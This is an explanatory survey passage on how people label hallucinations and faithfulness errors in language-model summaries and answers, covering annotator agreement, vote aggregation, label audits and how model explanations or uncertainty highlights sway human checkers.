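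Nearly all the false alarms involved the newer models' summaries, where they made up 14 of the 43 rejections, compared with one of 22 for the older models' summaries. GPT-4's instructions required it to name a possible inconsistency even if the summary had none. The newer models' summaries were more often faithful, so more of its suggestions for them must have been wrong.

Subbiah and colleagues also tested other methods that they didn't use in the main study. They tested them on the 33 older summaries, 25 of which are unfaithful according to the merged labels. The table compares these methods with the one they kept, which is in the last row.

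| What the Upwork workers saw with the story and summary | Summaries rejected | Of these, unfaithful in the merged labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 12 | 12 |
| A critique by Claude | 12 | 9 |
| One possible error, with GPT-4's arguments for and against | 19 | 16 |
| Several possible errors from GPT-4 | 22 | 21 |

Workers who read Claude's critique did no better than they would have by picking 12 summaries at random. In one published example, the critique correctly identifies an error, but calls it minor and concludes that the summary is otherwise consistent. A worker could easily take that as a reason to accept the summary. The groups were small and contained different people, though, and the group in the last row has an advantage because its confirmed rejections are part of the merged labels.

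### How the labels change a detector's score

The choice of labels also affected how good automatic detectors looked next to experts. The best detector split each summary into claims and had GPT-4 check them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was 67% against the sentence labels. The authors scored 69% against the same labels, so the detector seemed nearly as good as these experts. Against the merged labels, the detector scored 65% and the authors scored 86%.

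The 86% figure is inflated because the merged labels count every rejection by the authors as correct. Even so, a researcher with only the sentence labels would have had little reason to think the experts were better than the detector.

Subbiah and colleagues recommend using several groups of annotators and more than one method. They favour labelling by sentence or claim when false alarms matter most, and propose adding model suggestions and having someone review the results when missed errors matter most. The case that sentence labels are precise is weaker than it looks, because the merged labels accepted every rejection by the workers who labelled sentences. The authors had cleared 11 of the rejected summaries after discussion, and the study assumes they missed errors in all 11.

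### Errors or interpretations

Some of the 11 may have been reasonable disagreements. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) went back to the 568 sentences in these summaries and marked the ones whose faithfulness depends on interpretation. They included most of the sentences labeled "unfaithful". In one story, a strange figure abducts the narrator in a beam of light, and the summary says aliens did it. Many readers accept this, while others point out that the story never mentions aliens.

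If many errors are of this kind, merging labels from several groups will add strict readings as well as real errors. The true number of unfaithful summaries could therefore be lower than 60, even though each method probably missed some errors.

The follow-up also found much lower agreement than the first study's kappa of 0.85 would suggest. For 15 of the stories, all three annotators gave the same label to 73% of the sentences in the models' summaries. This means at most 82% of pairs of labels matched, and because kappa can't exceed raw agreement, it was at most 0.82. These stories may have been harder than the rest, or the 0.85 may partly reflect how the first study calculated kappa. All three annotators agreed on 76% of the sentences in graduate students' summaries of the same stories, so the ambiguity isn't limited to summaries written by models.

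The researchers then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite ambiguous sentences to stay closer to the story. All three workers agreed on 36% of the original sentences and 57% of the rewritten ones, but these percentages don't correct for chance. A majority of workers accepted 20% of the originals and 89% of the rewrites, and people who accept nearly everything are more often unanimous by chance. If workers chose between two labels, the published figures imply that all three would agree by chance on roughly 27% to 40% of the originals and 44% to 56% of the rewrites. Rewriting made the sentences more acceptable to workers, but it may not have improved agreement beyond chance.

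### Annotators who already know the book

Paying someone to read a whole novel just to check a summary would be very expensive, so Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, recruited 14 people through Upwork who had already read one or more recent books for pleasure. Five models summarised 26 books averaging about 121,000 tokens, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence from the book where they could.

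A reader earned $200 for checking all five summaries of a book and took about 11 hours. That is over five minutes per claim, more than ten times as long as the pay for the FActScore biographies covered.

Knowing the whole book helps readers judge claims that no single passage proves or disproves. About half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning to reject. One reader said they could tell right away whether a claim about the book's themes was true, but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it.

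This makes the labels hard for anyone else to audit. The readers' quotations covered every part of their reasoning in only 52% of the cases examined, and even relevant quotations often gave too little context for someone who hadn't read the book. GPT-4 Turbo also did worse at identifying unfaithful claims when it saw the readers' quotations (an F1 score of 0.26) than when it saw the entire book (0.39).

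Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the books. The two readers of each book agreed on 91% of 115 claims, with a kappa of 0.62. If we treat the labels as simply "faithful" or "not faithful", those figures imply that each reader challenged about 15 claims, including about ten that both challenged. So they disagreed on about half of the roughly 20 claims that either challenged.

Individual readers were more consistent with themselves. When the first and last summaries of a book made the same claim, the reader gave it the same label both times in all 46 cases examined. That rules out careless labelling, but a reader who misremembers the plot will repeat the mistake.

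The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't read the books, so it can't show how much familiarity improves the labels. Familiarity may even make some labels worse, because readers may rely on memory instead of checking the text. The instructions said that readers shouldn't need to reread the book to check most claims, although they could search its text. Memory is probably good enough to reject a false claim about who married whom, but less reliable for the small details that made StorySumm's errors hard to find, such as whether a character was insulted by the man who turned her down or by his husband.

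In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked writers to judge summaries of their own unpublished stories, which they knew better than anyone else. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 each made faithfulness mistakes in more than half of their summaries. That rate is closer to the 63% in StorySumm's merged labels than to the 36% in its sentence labels, but the two studies used different stories and some different models.

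### Tests with newer models

In StorySumm, errors already seemed to be getting harder to find. Nine of the 15 unfaithful summaries from the older models were easy cases by the sentence workers' labels, compared with five of the 20 from the newer models. More recent studies use newer models but don't repeat StorySumm's comparison of several groups.

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured annotator recall directly, though for contradictions within a story rather than errors in a summary. A Qwen3 model wrote 200 stories with 1,000 planted contradictions, such as a character's eyes changing colour. Two professional novelists found an average of 14% each according to the paper's results table, or 17% according to its text. An automatic checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini found 55%.

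The novelists earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days. Even at ten hours a day, they would have had only six minutes to read each story and write up its contradictions. Their low recall therefore reflects those conditions more than what a careful reader can find. About a third of their marks matched no planted contradiction, but some of these may have been real mistakes the model made by accident.

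Comparing two versions of a summary is much easier. *LongNovel* (2026) tests detectors on summaries of long passages from novels, using both planted errors and errors that models made. Two annotators checked 204 of the test summaries by comparing a faulty and a sound version of each with the source, and their agreement was 0.902. This format may explain much of the high agreement, as with the paired answers about the Tower of Pisa.

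The detectors in that study had to judge one summary at a time. Their balanced accuracy varied with passage length, from 74% to 81% for GPT-5.2, 67% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 79% to 83% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The study includes no human score for the same task.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which isn't about stories, collects models' verdicts only after people have labelled the summaries, so the verdicts can't sway the first annotators. While labelling, annotators have an automatic tool to help them find relevant passages in the source. They can also mark a sentence as ambiguous, an option for cases like the alien abduction. Several language models then judge most of the other sentences, and any disagreement with the human label flags a possible mistake. As in the SAFE audit, errors that people and models both accept go unnoticed.

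## Answers drawn from long documents: combining votes and living with label errors

An annotator can check a short-story summary against a page or two of text, but many chatbots now answer questions from retrieved documents that can be much longer. Checking these answers is hard, and one way to reduce mistakes is to collect several labels for each sentence and combine them. This works well as long as the annotators don't make the same mistakes.

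In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tried this on TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers from three models. The source texts average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000, or roughly 15,000 words. To get more errors from a limited budget, they chose questions on which one model's answer shared little wording with the known correct answer. The final labels mark 35% of the answers as unfaithful, but because of how the questions were chosen, that isn't a normal error rate.

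TRIVIA+ was designed to use errors that models had made naturally, because planted errors can be too easy to find. A fine-tuned detector had an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model wrote wrong answers on request, but only 0.66 on TRIVIA+.

### Four labels and up to six votes

The 18 annotators, all fluent in English, gave each sentence one of four labels: supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. "Supplementary" covers remarks that don't bear on the question, such as a statement that the answer reflects the model's understanding. The labels measure faithfulness to the source, so a true statement can still be unsupported. In one example from the guidelines, an answer calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. The source quotes Docter but doesn't give his job, so the right label is "not mentioned". An annotator who already knows his job could easily label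 the sentence "supported".

In the first round, which covered about a third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted. If fewer than three of those four votes matched, another two people voted. Chen and colleagues then removed several weak annotators, and three of the remaining ones labelled each sentence in the rest of the data. A majority vote decided each sentence's label.

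An answer counts as unfaithful if even one sentence contradicts the source document or says something the document doesn't mention. Wrongly rejecting a single sentence is therefore enough to fail a faithful answer. If annotators wrongly rejected 3% of sound sentences, and these errors were independent, about 14% of faithful five-sentence answers would fail.

### How the Dawid-Skene model finds weak annotators

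To decide whom to remove, the researchers used Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which estimates the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together, without an answer key. The process often starts with the majority label as the provisional answer for each item. The next step is to calculate how often each annotator gives each label when the provisional answer is, say, "supported". The model then uses those rates to weight the votes, which changes some provisional answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

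Suppose two labels are equally common, and one annotator is right 90% of the time while two others are each right 65% of the time. The first annotator accepts a sentence and the other two reject it. The first vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for acceptance. Each of the other votes gives odds of 0.65 to 0.35, or about 1.9 to 1, for rejection, and together they give about 3.4 to 1. The model therefore accepts the sentence, with odds of about 2.6 to 1, whereas a majority vote would reject it.

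The standard model assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label. If most annotators overlook the same error, the model will probably treat their shared mistake as the correct answer and give a lower reliability estimate to the one person who noticed the error. Filtering annotators by these estimates could then remove a careful one. Testing low-scoring annotators on items with known answers would reduce this risk.

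### Why agreement wasn't more accurate

After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If there were only two labels and mistakes were independent, both annotators would be right on 59% of sentences (0.77²) and both wrong on 5% (0.23²). The labels they agreed on would then be right about 92% of the time (0.59 / 0.64).

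With four labels, agreed labels should be right more often, because two people who are both wrong may choose different wrong labels. If they picked evenly among the three wrong ones, agreed labels would be right about 97% of the time. Differences in skill wouldn't explain the shortfall, since randomly paired annotators with an average accuracy of 77% would do about as well. The most likely explanation is that some sentences are harder than others, so annotators make mistakes on the same ones. If the test was small, the gap between 89% and 92% could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 89% and 97%.

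The benefit of adding votes would depend on how difficult the hard sentences are. The table shows three invented patterns, all with two labels and an individual accuracy of 77%. The second and third also match the observed 89%.

| Annotators' accuracy on different sentences | Two who agree | Majority of three | Majority of nine | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% on every sentence | 92% | 87% | 97% | 100% |
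| 92% on half, 62% on the other half | 89% | 83% | 89% | 100% |
| 82% on nine tenths, 31% on one tenth | 89% | 85% | 90% | 90% |

In the last row, most annotators mislabel the same tenth of the sentences, so more votes only make the wrong labels look more secure. We can't tell from the published figures which of the last two rows is closer to the truth. In StorySumm, several groups each missed errors that others found, which suggests that at least some sentences mislead most annotators.

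A related weakness of the first-round rule is that sentences get more votes only when the first two people disagree. At the accuracies measured after training, they would agree on at least two thirds of sentences, and 11% of those labels would be wrong. So at least about 7% of all sentences would get a wrong label without a third person looking at them. Collecting three votes on every sentence, as in the second round, at least gives a third person the chance to disagree. Fleiss' kappa on cases with three votes was 0.46, which indicates moderate agreement.

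Long sources may have made the labels less accurate, but the results don't show whether they did. All six detectors had F1 scores 0.09 to 0.23 lower on sources over 5,000 characters than on sources under 1,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the detectors, but a detector's score also falls if the labels it is scored against become less accurate. Long sources also had a smaller share of unfaithful answers (28% against 40%), and F1 tends to fall when there are fewer errors to find. Separate kappas for short and long sources would help show how much of the drop comes from the labels.

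### What wrong labels do to detectors

Chen and colleagues also deliberately added errors to their labels to see how detectors' scores would change. They treated the combined human labels as correct and created three altered sets, changing 15% of the labels in each. In the first, they flipped labels at random. In the second, they adopted the dissenting votes of one or more randomly chosen annotators. In the third, they replaced final labels with randomly chosen dissenting votes. In a fourth set, all the labels came from a language model.

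The table shows the measured accuracy of three detectors against each set of test labels. The detectors didn't change, except that the researchers reset the fine-tuned model's cut-off for each set.

| Test labels | LLM judge | LLM judge shown three examples | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined human labels | 75% | 74% | 73% |
| 15% flipped at random | 66% | 66% | 61% |
| Dissenting annotators | 72% | 72% | 72% |
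| Random dissenting votes | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| A language model's labels | not tested | 93% | 69% |

Randomly flipping labels lowers the first two scores by about the expected amount. If 15% of labels are flipped, a detector that is right 75% of the time should match about 68% of the resulting labels (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15).

Using the dissenting annotators' labels lowers the LLM judge's score by only two or three points. If those labels changed exactly 15% of the total, the judge must have already disagreed with the original label on about 42% of the affected answers, compared with 25% of all answers. So people and models tend to have trouble with the same answers, or the combined human labels are less reliable on those answers. In either case, ordinary annotation mistakes lower a detector's score less than random ones would.

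The 93% in the last row is the most misleading figure. The labels seem to come from the same judge without the three examples, so the figure mostly measures the judge's consistency with itself. The judge matched human labels 74% of the time. A developer who tests a detector on labels from a similar model could also mistake agreement between models for accuracy.

Errors in training labels did less damage. The fine-tuned detector's F1 score fell from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64, and the scores of detectors given only a few labelled examples hardly changed. The paper's introduction says that errors concentrated on particular items hurt detection significantly, unlike random errors, but its results section reports no significant difference between the two. With only 645 answers in the test set, the study could easily miss a difference of two or three points.

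The paper gives the error level as 15% for all four sets of labels, but it also reports that the language model that produced one set was only 74.9% accurate, which means about 25% of that set's labels were wrong. Training on that set still did no more harm than training on the others.

### Errors missing from human explanations

If annotators miss the same errors, a new source of suggestions may help more than another vote. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. They used DeFacto, a set of news summaries in which people had explained the errors they found. The researchers rewrote the explanations for 1,650 of the summaries as a separate description of each error, and noticed that many errors were missing.

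They then asked GPT-4o to list as many possible errors as it could and reviewed its suggestions themselves. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. The 1,627 already included some errors they had added while rewriting, so the original annotators' recall was at most about 76%.

The results were worse for the 500 summaries that DeFacto labelled consistent, 128 of which contained errors. The dataset's final counts imply that the researchers couldn't decide on another 88 and dropped them. That leaves 284, or 57%, that kept their original label.

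Some of the undecided cases involve very small differences. One source says that "the time came for" the astronaut Chris Hadfield to depart from the space station, while the summary says he left. The researchers dropped 181 undecided summaries, including some from the group with known errors. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the task easier than finding errors in practice.

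Two people reviewed GPT-4o's suggestions for 150 of the summaries. They agreed on 88% of the suggestions, with a kappa of 0.73, though this score leaves out errors that GPT-4o didn't suggest. Each of the other summaries had one reviewer. GPT-4o's prompt also stated that every summary was inconsistent, so the reviewers had to reject many false suggestions, as in StorySumm.

The study also shows which errors a model is likely to miss. When GPT-4o was later tested as a detector, the researchers examined 150 errors it had missed. In 102 of them, the summary added a true detail that wasn't in the source, such as the name of the asteroid on which a Japanese spacecraft had landed. When the researchers replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of them. It apparently accepted the original details because they matched its existing knowledge. Annotators with general knowledge can make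 the same mistake, as in the Pete Docter example, so a model is a poor safeguard against this type of error.

### Audits of existing labels

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used language models to find suspicious labels in existing datasets. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, they took 160 items from each of four datasets labelled for whether a text is consistent with a source, and had four models label them again. Where the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the paper's authors judged the item without seeing the verdict or the label.

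| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39% | 17% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34% | 21% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 18% | 8% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 23% | 6% |

Across the four datasets, the two experts sided with the models in about 84 of 182 disputes, or 46%, well below the 76% in the audit of SAFE. The models were right more often when they were confident. Above 95% confidence, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. The task was also hard for the experts, whose kappa was 0.49 at first and 0.85 after discussion.

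In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had four models check each of 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, some of them built on specialist questions that a later section covers. If a model disagreed with the label and three automatic judges approved its reasoning, two of five authors inspected the item. Of the 344 items they inspected, 117 had wrong labels (6.7% of all 1,749), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%) and 68 were mistakes by the models.

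The two reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the items in the first round, before they took a second look at many of the disputed ones. They had read the model's reasoning, which may have swayed them, whereas the experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues judged without it. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had first filtered out nearly half of the examples and balanced the labels.

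The totals before and after the audit imply that most of its corrections changed "not supported" to "supported". The original annotators had therefore raised false alarms more often than they had missed errors, at least among the labels the audit corrected. DeFacto had the opposite problem, but its auditors had asked GPT-4o to look only for errors the annotators had missed, and the mistakes an audit finds depend partly on what auditors ask the model to look for.

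### How the rankings changed

Correcting the labels substantially changed the rankings of some of the nine detectors in each study. Nahum and colleagues ranked detectors by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector rates a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one. Seo and colleagues used the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

| Study and detector | Rank and score on original labels | Rank and score after the audit |
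|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues: GPT-4 | 3rd (0.81) | 1st (0.93) |
| Nahum and colleagues: DeBERTa-v3 | 2nd (0.84) | 8th (0.80) |
| Seo and colleagues: o1 | 3rd (0.73) | 2nd (0.85) |
| Seo and colleagues: MiniCheck | 2nd (0.73) | 5th (0.81) |

DeBERTa-v3 was trained on data with the original kind of labels, so it may have learned to label text as the annotators did, mistakes included. That would raise its score on the old test labels and lower it on the corrected ones.

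However, both audits favour large language models because they corrected a label only if such a model had objected to it. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the models' combined verdict matched 72% of the original labels and 85% of the corrected ones. Agreement could only rise, because nobody rechecked the 458 labels that the models had accepted. If 10% of those were wrong, the real agreement would be about 77%. The SAFE audit did not recheck accepted labels either. GPT-4 also helped to choose which labels the experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues would review. Seo and colleagues excluded from their ranking the four models that had flagged items, which is fairer, but models with similar training may still benefit.

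### Two new sets of labels for RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a widely used collection of answers and summaries in which annotators marked the spans that the source didn't support. According to the blogger cobusgreyling, two people labelled each response, and a third reviewed large differences. The first two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, and 78.8% of the time on spans.

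Later annotators found many more errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that one team relabelled 408 of the responses using two independent annotators, which raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Two of the paper's authors then relabelled 2,675 responses and found "1.68× more hallucination cases" than the original labels, which presumably means 1.68 times as many. If most of the new cases are real, the original pairs of annotators often agreed because neither person had noticed anything.

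The number of spans can grow without more errors being found, because someone may mark three short phrases instead of one long one. Yu and colleagues also built a detector, which had the best F1 score on their new labels (0.845, against 0.724 for the next best). They set the standard for the labels and the detector, so both may reflect an unusually strict reading of the source.

The audit by Seo and colleagues doesn't show the same pattern. Their sample had 100 statements from RAGTruth, half of them labelled as supported. After corrections, 50 were supported, 43 unsupported and seven ambiguous. If RAGTruth's annotators had missed many errors, the number of supported statements should have fallen, although corrections in the opposite direction could have offset the drop. The audit might also have overlooked details that were true but missing from the source, since models often accept those.

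*RAGTruth* (2024) counts unsupported details as hallucinations even when they may be true, but its annotators gave those details a separate mark, "implicit_true". Researchers can therefore leave those spans out when studying factual errors and keep them when studying faithfulness.

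## What annotators are shown: confident prose, search results and a model's opinion

When several annotators miss the same error, the cause may be something they all saw on the screen. A confident tone can make a false sentence look reliable, and a tool meant to help annotators can pass its mistakes on to everyone who uses it. Researchers have tested both effects by giving groups different versions of the same task.

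### Assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models answer how-to questions, describe products and summarise news articles. They set the tone of each answer with instructions that the annotators did not see. One instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, another was to sound authoritative and persuasive, and two others were to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked whether each of the 1,500 answers contained a factual error, and the authors labelled 300 of the answers themselves.

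| Tone requested | Crowd: answers with a factual error | Authors: answers with a factual error | Crowd rate as a share of the authors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

If the authors' labels are correct and their sample is typical, the last column gives an upper limit on the crowd's recall, because some of the crowd's marks may have been false alarms. The crowd marked errors in cautious answers three times as often as in assertive ones, although by the authors' count cautious answers were wrong about half as often. Complex language made little difference.

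The size of the effect is uncertain. The authors labelled only about 60 answers per tone, and these figures leave out answers in which the model refused to help. The gap between the crowd and the authors was 22 points for assertive answers and 5 for cautious ones, a difference of 17 points with a margin of error of roughly 15. The difference between assertive answers and those with no requested tone, about 6 points, could easily be due to chance.

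The models wrote a new answer for each tone, so the facts changed along with the wording, and cautious answers tended to be shorter. One cautious answer began with a disclaimer about limited knowledge of making sloe gin, a fairly clear sign that the rest needed checking. To isolate the effect of tone, a study would have to present the same claims in different styles.

The crowd's rates were low for every tone, probably because of how the task was set up. Workers could use Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Median pay worked out to just over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. About four annotators checked each answer and only the most common label was kept, so an error that only one of them noticed was usually left out of the results.

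Hosking and colleagues also found that a poor overall impression can lead annotators to report errors that aren't there. As an attention check, they sometimes paired a question with an answer to a different question. Such an answer is irrelevant, but no more likely to be false. They told workers to judge relevance and factual accuracy separately, but workers still marked more factual errors in these answers.

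### Counting over-reliance

Giving annotators a second opinion from a model might make their checking less superficial, but it risks over-reliance, which means accepting the model's judgement when it is wrong. Rejecting its judgement when it is right is called under-reliance.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of help for people checking short claims. It used 200 claims, half of them false, that people had written from Wikipedia to fool fact-checkers. Each of the 80 participants judged 20 claims and saw one of five displays. For one display, ChatGPT read ten Wikipedia passages and wrote a paragraph explaining why the claim was true or false. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

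The table shows what happened, per 100 claims, when people read that explanation.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT right (78 claims) | 68 | 10 |
| ChatGPT wrong (22 claims) | 8 | 14 |

The ten claims in the top right are cases of under-reliance. The 14 in the bottom right may not all be cases of over-reliance, because people who saw only the claim also misjudged about 11 of the 22 claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so the explanation added about three errors. On the 78 claims that ChatGPT got right, the explanation raised the number of correct judgements from about 48 to 68.

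The next table gives people's accuracy with all five displays, split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation had the right verdict.

| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for the claim and one against | 73% | 56% |

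Overall, people were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), but they took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. With both, they took 2.7 minutes and were still less accurate than with the passages alone when ChatGPT was wrong, although that difference could be due to chance. Agreeing with ChatGPT every time would have given an accuracy of 78%.

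Only 16 participants saw each display, and each of them saw about four claims that ChatGPT got wrong. The drop from 49% to 35% therefore has a margin of error of about 17 points, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that explanations do harm. Unlike an annotator with a search engine, the "nothing" group had no evidence to consult and was mostly guessing.

If people reacted in the same way to a better model, annotators would judge claims more accurately with its explanations than with passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Current models would probably be right more often than that on Wikipedia claims. But higher average accuracy doesn't make the labels suitable for testing the model that helped to produce them. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, but they match about 82% of the judgements by people who read its explanations and about 72% of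 those by people who read the passages. The first group's labels overstate ChatGPT's accuracy because people relied on it too much, and the second group's understate it because people made mistakes of their own.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran a larger experiment on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Trained raters supplied the reference labels. The researchers also trained a version of Gemini to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences, while people recruited online, who could do their own searches, were right 75.1% of the time.

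The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the model was least certain. Jain and colleagues ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, and on these 280, no more than 62% of the usable runs agreed on a verdict. The majority verdict was right for only 60.5% of the 280 sentences. Groups of about 72 people then saw different parts of the model's work.

| Shown with the sentence | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
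|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (estimate) |

The estimate in the last row follows from the other two figures and the model's accuracy. Reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the model was right, but lost most of that gain when it was wrong. Quotes helped less when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The quotes may have been sound even where the model drew the wrong conclusion from them, so a reader could still reach the right one.

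Participants shown a confidence score still did significantly worse than people without help when the model made a mistake. The score for these sentences was at most 62%, which the display presumably labelled "low", and participants had also read warnings that the model could be wrong. Showing only the verdict, without reasoning or a score, did not significantly reduce accuracy.

Evidence did better than verdicts here partly because the model was little better than chance on these sentences. Some of the other displays did better than quotes on sentences where the model was more confident, but those sentences need a human annotator least.

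Jain and colleagues therefore suggest that the model label the sentences it is sure about and people label the rest. This procedure was 91.3% accurate when people saw the quotes and 89.3% accurate when they had no help. Some of the difference may be due to practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part in the version with quotes. In a later round, the procedure was 90.3% accurate with experienced people who had no help.

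### Arguments for both sides

Showing people arguments on both sides is another way to keep them from following a single verdict. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% where the explanation was right. People often chose the more convincing side, and ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a false claim. For example, when arguing that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, ChatGPT repeated the ranking as fact, though he ranked fifth.

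Jain and colleagues got a similar result when they showed people the model's best argument for each of two opposite verdicts. People didn't over-rely on either argument, but their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of people with no help. This display had twice as much text as any other, so some participants may have ignored it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a more favourable result. People who saw arguments for and against an answer were the least likely to trust a wrong one, and they still judged answers accurately. But the experiment deliberately prevented people from checking the answer, which annotators can normally do. Seeing both sides may help people who have no evidence but add little for those who do.

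Studies also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's answers to 122 difficult items raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, though that rise could be due to chance. The paper calls this over-reliance because people adopted wrong answers more often than not. It would not count as over-reliance under the stricter test that Jain and colleagues use, because people did no worse than they would have without help.

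### Practice, pay and time

Help that works for beginners may not work for experienced annotators. By the third round of the DeepMind experiments, people with no help were right on 74.1% of the 280 hard sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round. Showing them quotes no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the model's verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The model hadn't changed, but people were now right more often on their own, so following it could turn more correct answers into wrong ones.

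Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to participants who got at least 80% of their judgements right. The bonus didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, and people who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. It did raise unassisted participants' accuracy on the sentences that the model got wrong, from about 61% to 67%.

People worked more slowly with every display than without help. Those shown only search results took the longest but were no more accurate than those without help. Accuracy improved because of the selected quotes.

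### Highlighting doubtful passages

A tool could also save time by highlighting the words in a long answer that are most likely to be wrong. One way to find them is to have the model answer the same question several times and mark whatever changes. If some answers give Marie Curie's 1911 prize as Physics and others as Chemistry, the tool highlights the field. But the prize was in Chemistry, so the tool misses the error if every answer gives Physics.

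*SpanUQ* (2026) shows how much such a tool might miss. People who hadn't built the tool checked 2,000 spans from a Qwen3 model's answers, and had to cite an outside source for every judgement. Of the 291 spans that the method rated most uncertain, 77.7% were wrong (about 226 errors), compared with 8.6% of the other 1,709 (about 147 errors). An annotator who checked only the uncertain spans could therefore find at most about 61% of the errors. That is efficient, since those spans are only 15% of the total, but it misses too many errors to produce good reference labels. The estimate is approximate because only one person checked each span.

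The 61% also holds only if people react sensibly to the highlights. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with the help of the same GPT-4o-mini responses, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and each of the others saw it for either the whole response, each reasoning step or each word. In the word-level version, a darker red background meant the model had given the word a lower probability.

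Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often, perhaps because they took the absence of red as a sign that the rest was right. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. This makes sense for the word highlights, because if half the responses are wrong and people agree more with right and wrong ones alike, the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out. A word's probability is also a poor guide to truth, because a model can split probability between two synonyms and assign a high probability to a false date.

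Marking uncertainty by reasoning step had a different drawback, because people then searched the web and opened the supplied links less often. Apparently they relied on the uncertainty scores for some of the checking. This is a problem for annotation, where highlights should prompt people to search.

Other studies of highlighting have also had mixed results. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which highlights based on factuality made responses easier to check and increased trust. In another, highlighting uncertain parts reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct responses. If annotators did the same, their false alarms could raise the measured error rate without anyone finding more real errors.

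Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence scores. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she didn't need to. In their main experiment, with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels had small effects on how accurate a response seemed, and the effects vanished once people learned whether it was correct. The experiment didn't test how well people find errors, so it provides little direct evidence about annotation. But the interviews suggest that researchers who show a score should explain what it means.

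### From single claims to long answers

None of the experiments on evidence and explanations required people to find an error in a long answer. Si and colleagues used isolated claims. In the DeepMind study, people could see Gemini's full response, but the researchers had already picked out the sentence to judge. The results therefore apply best to the stage after someone has split an answer into sentences or atomic facts. They don't show whether a tool would help annotators notice a doubtful claim, or an error that appears only when they read two sentences together.

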